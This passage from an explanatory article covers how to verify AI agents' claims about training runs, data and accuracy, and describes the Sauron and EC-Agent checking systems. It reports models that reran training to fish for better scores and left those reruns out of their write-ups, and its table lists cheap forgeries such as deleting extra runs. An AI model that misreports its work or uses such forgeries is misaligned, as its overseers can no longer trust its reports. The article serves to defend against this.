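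Inspecting such records takes people's time. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build other AI agents, uses a deliberately oversensitive program to search the files, model calls and event log of each run for signs of leaked answers. Across seven tasks, the program reported 348 hits, and a person who read them all found no real leak. One trigger was the phrase "ground truth", which agents used for test cases they had made up themselves. At two minutes per hit, reading all 348 would take nearly 12 hours.

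### How many attempts?

Retraining a model doesn't reveal how many attempts the agent made, because the best of twenty models also retrains to the same hash. Zhao proves that the agent's own log doesn't reveal this either. An agent that trained one model and an agent that trained twenty but logged only the last produce identical logs, so no rule based only on the log can accept the first agent and reject the second.

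Agents do leave attempts out of their write-ups. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better training method. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up at all. The researchers could see what the write-ups left out because they had the transcripts.

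To support the claim of a single attempt, the verifier has to control everywhere the agent could train. It could run a job server that numbers each training run, and give the agent no other GPU. A second job would then contradict the claim. The server may cost little, but the restriction slows the agent's work, and both sides have to agree beforehand whether a crashed run counts as an attempt. The agent could still try out settings on a few hundred messages using the CPU where it writes its code.

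Whether this is worth the trouble depends on why the number of attempts matters. Twenty configurations that are all 90% accurate, each tested on a different 500 messages, will produce a best score of about 92.5% by luck alone. In a similar case, reported in *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), one configuration had a lower error in the original search than in any of ten later retrainings. Testing the chosen configuration on fresh messages removes this inflation, however many configurations the agent tried, so a company that only wants a good classifier can drop the claim about attempts. A researcher comparing training methods still needs it, because a method that got twenty tries has an unfair advantage over one that got a single try.

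| Claim | Cheapest forgery | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only permitted data | Add outside data and don't mention them | Retraining in a closed environment, with a matching hash | Outside data may have influenced the settings |
| The agent trained this model | Deliver a downloaded or leftover model | The same retraining | The agent may have copied the script |
| 92% accuracy | Type "92%" | Hash first, then a test by the verifier on 1,000 fresh messages | A 90% model passes about half the time; other kinds of messages remain untested |
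| One configuration | Train twenty models and delete nineteen | A job server that the verifier controls, and no other GPU | Small trials on the ordinary processor |

### Two systems that check claim by claim

Few people have time to do this by hand for every report. Two systems published in 2026 automate part of it.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) presents Sauron, a system that grades an agent's work against a list of criteria. One language model searches the final files and the record of the run, and proposes small factual claims, each with the location of its evidence. A separate step looks up that location and checks the claim. A program compares exact values, and a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage judges everything else. A verdict of "met" counts only if claims that passed this check support it. In one example, an agent reported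 that a user had spent $1,147 at Amazon, but the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48.

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron's verdicts with human verdicts on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. Sauron's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 0.96 out of 1. The best competing system scored 0.92 and cost more. Sauron disagreed with the humans in 65 cases, nearly always about what the criterion meant rather than about the evidence, which is a good reason to word criteria carefully in the first step.

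They also planted failures in 637 runs. Sauron flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the matching clean ones, at 21 cents each. A grader that read only the agent's final answer did worse than chance, flagging 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones. Nobody tested Sauron against an agent that had learned to fool it, so the 3% of faulty runs it missed is not a soundness error.

*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which an answer's citation and log are both genuine but don't belong together. Its system, EC-Agent, creates a receipt for each claim that fixes the claim's exact position in the answer, the passage that is supposed to support it, the steps that led to it and the version of the source. When Hu and colleagues swapped parts between otherwise valid records 1,280 times, EC-Agent detected 1,275 of the swaps. When they swapped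 only the claims, a citation plus a separate log exposed 18% of the swaps, and adding a shared run number raised this to only 23%.

For the classifier, such a receipt would show that "92%" comes from testing the delivered model, not from another run. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most unsupported numbers in AI-written papers were real but misplaced, and they built a simpler checker for this problem that works on ordinary result files. Human readers agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only 23% of all claims, and the readers could trace most of the others too, so a missing certificate is a reason to look more closely at a claim, not to reject it. Sauron is stricter and counts a criterion as unmet if it finds no evidence. That rule makes sense for a grader whose verdicts reward an agent in training, but it is harsh for a reader deciding whether to trust a paper.

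A valid receipt from EC-Agent doesn't mean the passage supports the claim. A simple test for shared words accepted all 16 misleading claims that Hu and colleagues wrote to fool it. A stricter test, which also compares names, numbers and dates, still accepted 7% of the unsupported claims in a set of 384 pairs.

Both systems automate the first step's division into claims and check each claim against a source, but they assume that the existing record is reliable. If the agent tested the classifier on its training messages and logged 92%, EC-Agent would correctly tie the claim to that log entry. Sauron would flag the problem only if one of its criteria covered which messages the agent had used. Neither would detect nineteen training runs missing from the record. The 1,000 fresh messages are more useful here because they give the verifier evidence that didn't exist before.

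### When to rerun the work or use a checklist

Designing evidence takes time, and for short jobs it is often cheaper to repeat the work. Let D be the cost of designing the evidence, c the cost of checking it for one job, and R the cost of rerunning one job. The design pays off after

D / (R − c)

jobs. If the design costs $2,000 and each check costs $1, it pays off after 100 jobs when a rerun costs $21. When a rerun costs 50 cents, as for the classifier, it never does. Zhao gives an even clearer case, a benchmark whose complete results anyone can reproduce in about a second.

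At the other extreme, rechecking a stored record in EC-Agent takes 1.31 milliseconds. Running the agent again takes 16.88 seconds, nearly 13,000 times as long, which matters when there are millions of answers to check.

A single rerun is not enough if results vary from run to run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* estimated that detecting the benefit of one model upgrade would take about 21 runs with each model, and telling two coding agents apart would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. A rerun also can't reveal what someone left out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an agent supplied a single script that reproduced all its results. The researchers still read its model calls and all the code it had saved to look for hidden or misrepresented experiments, and found none.

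Checklists are useful when the danger is forgetfulness rather than fraud. An agent that has to fill in "number of training runs" may report a number it would otherwise omit, though the verifier shouldn't treat that number as proof. Checklists are even more useful to the verifier, who has no reason to cheat but can easily forget a step. For the classifier, the verifier's checklist could include whether the hash arrived before anyone drew the messages, whether the agent could have read them, and whether someone has read the training script.
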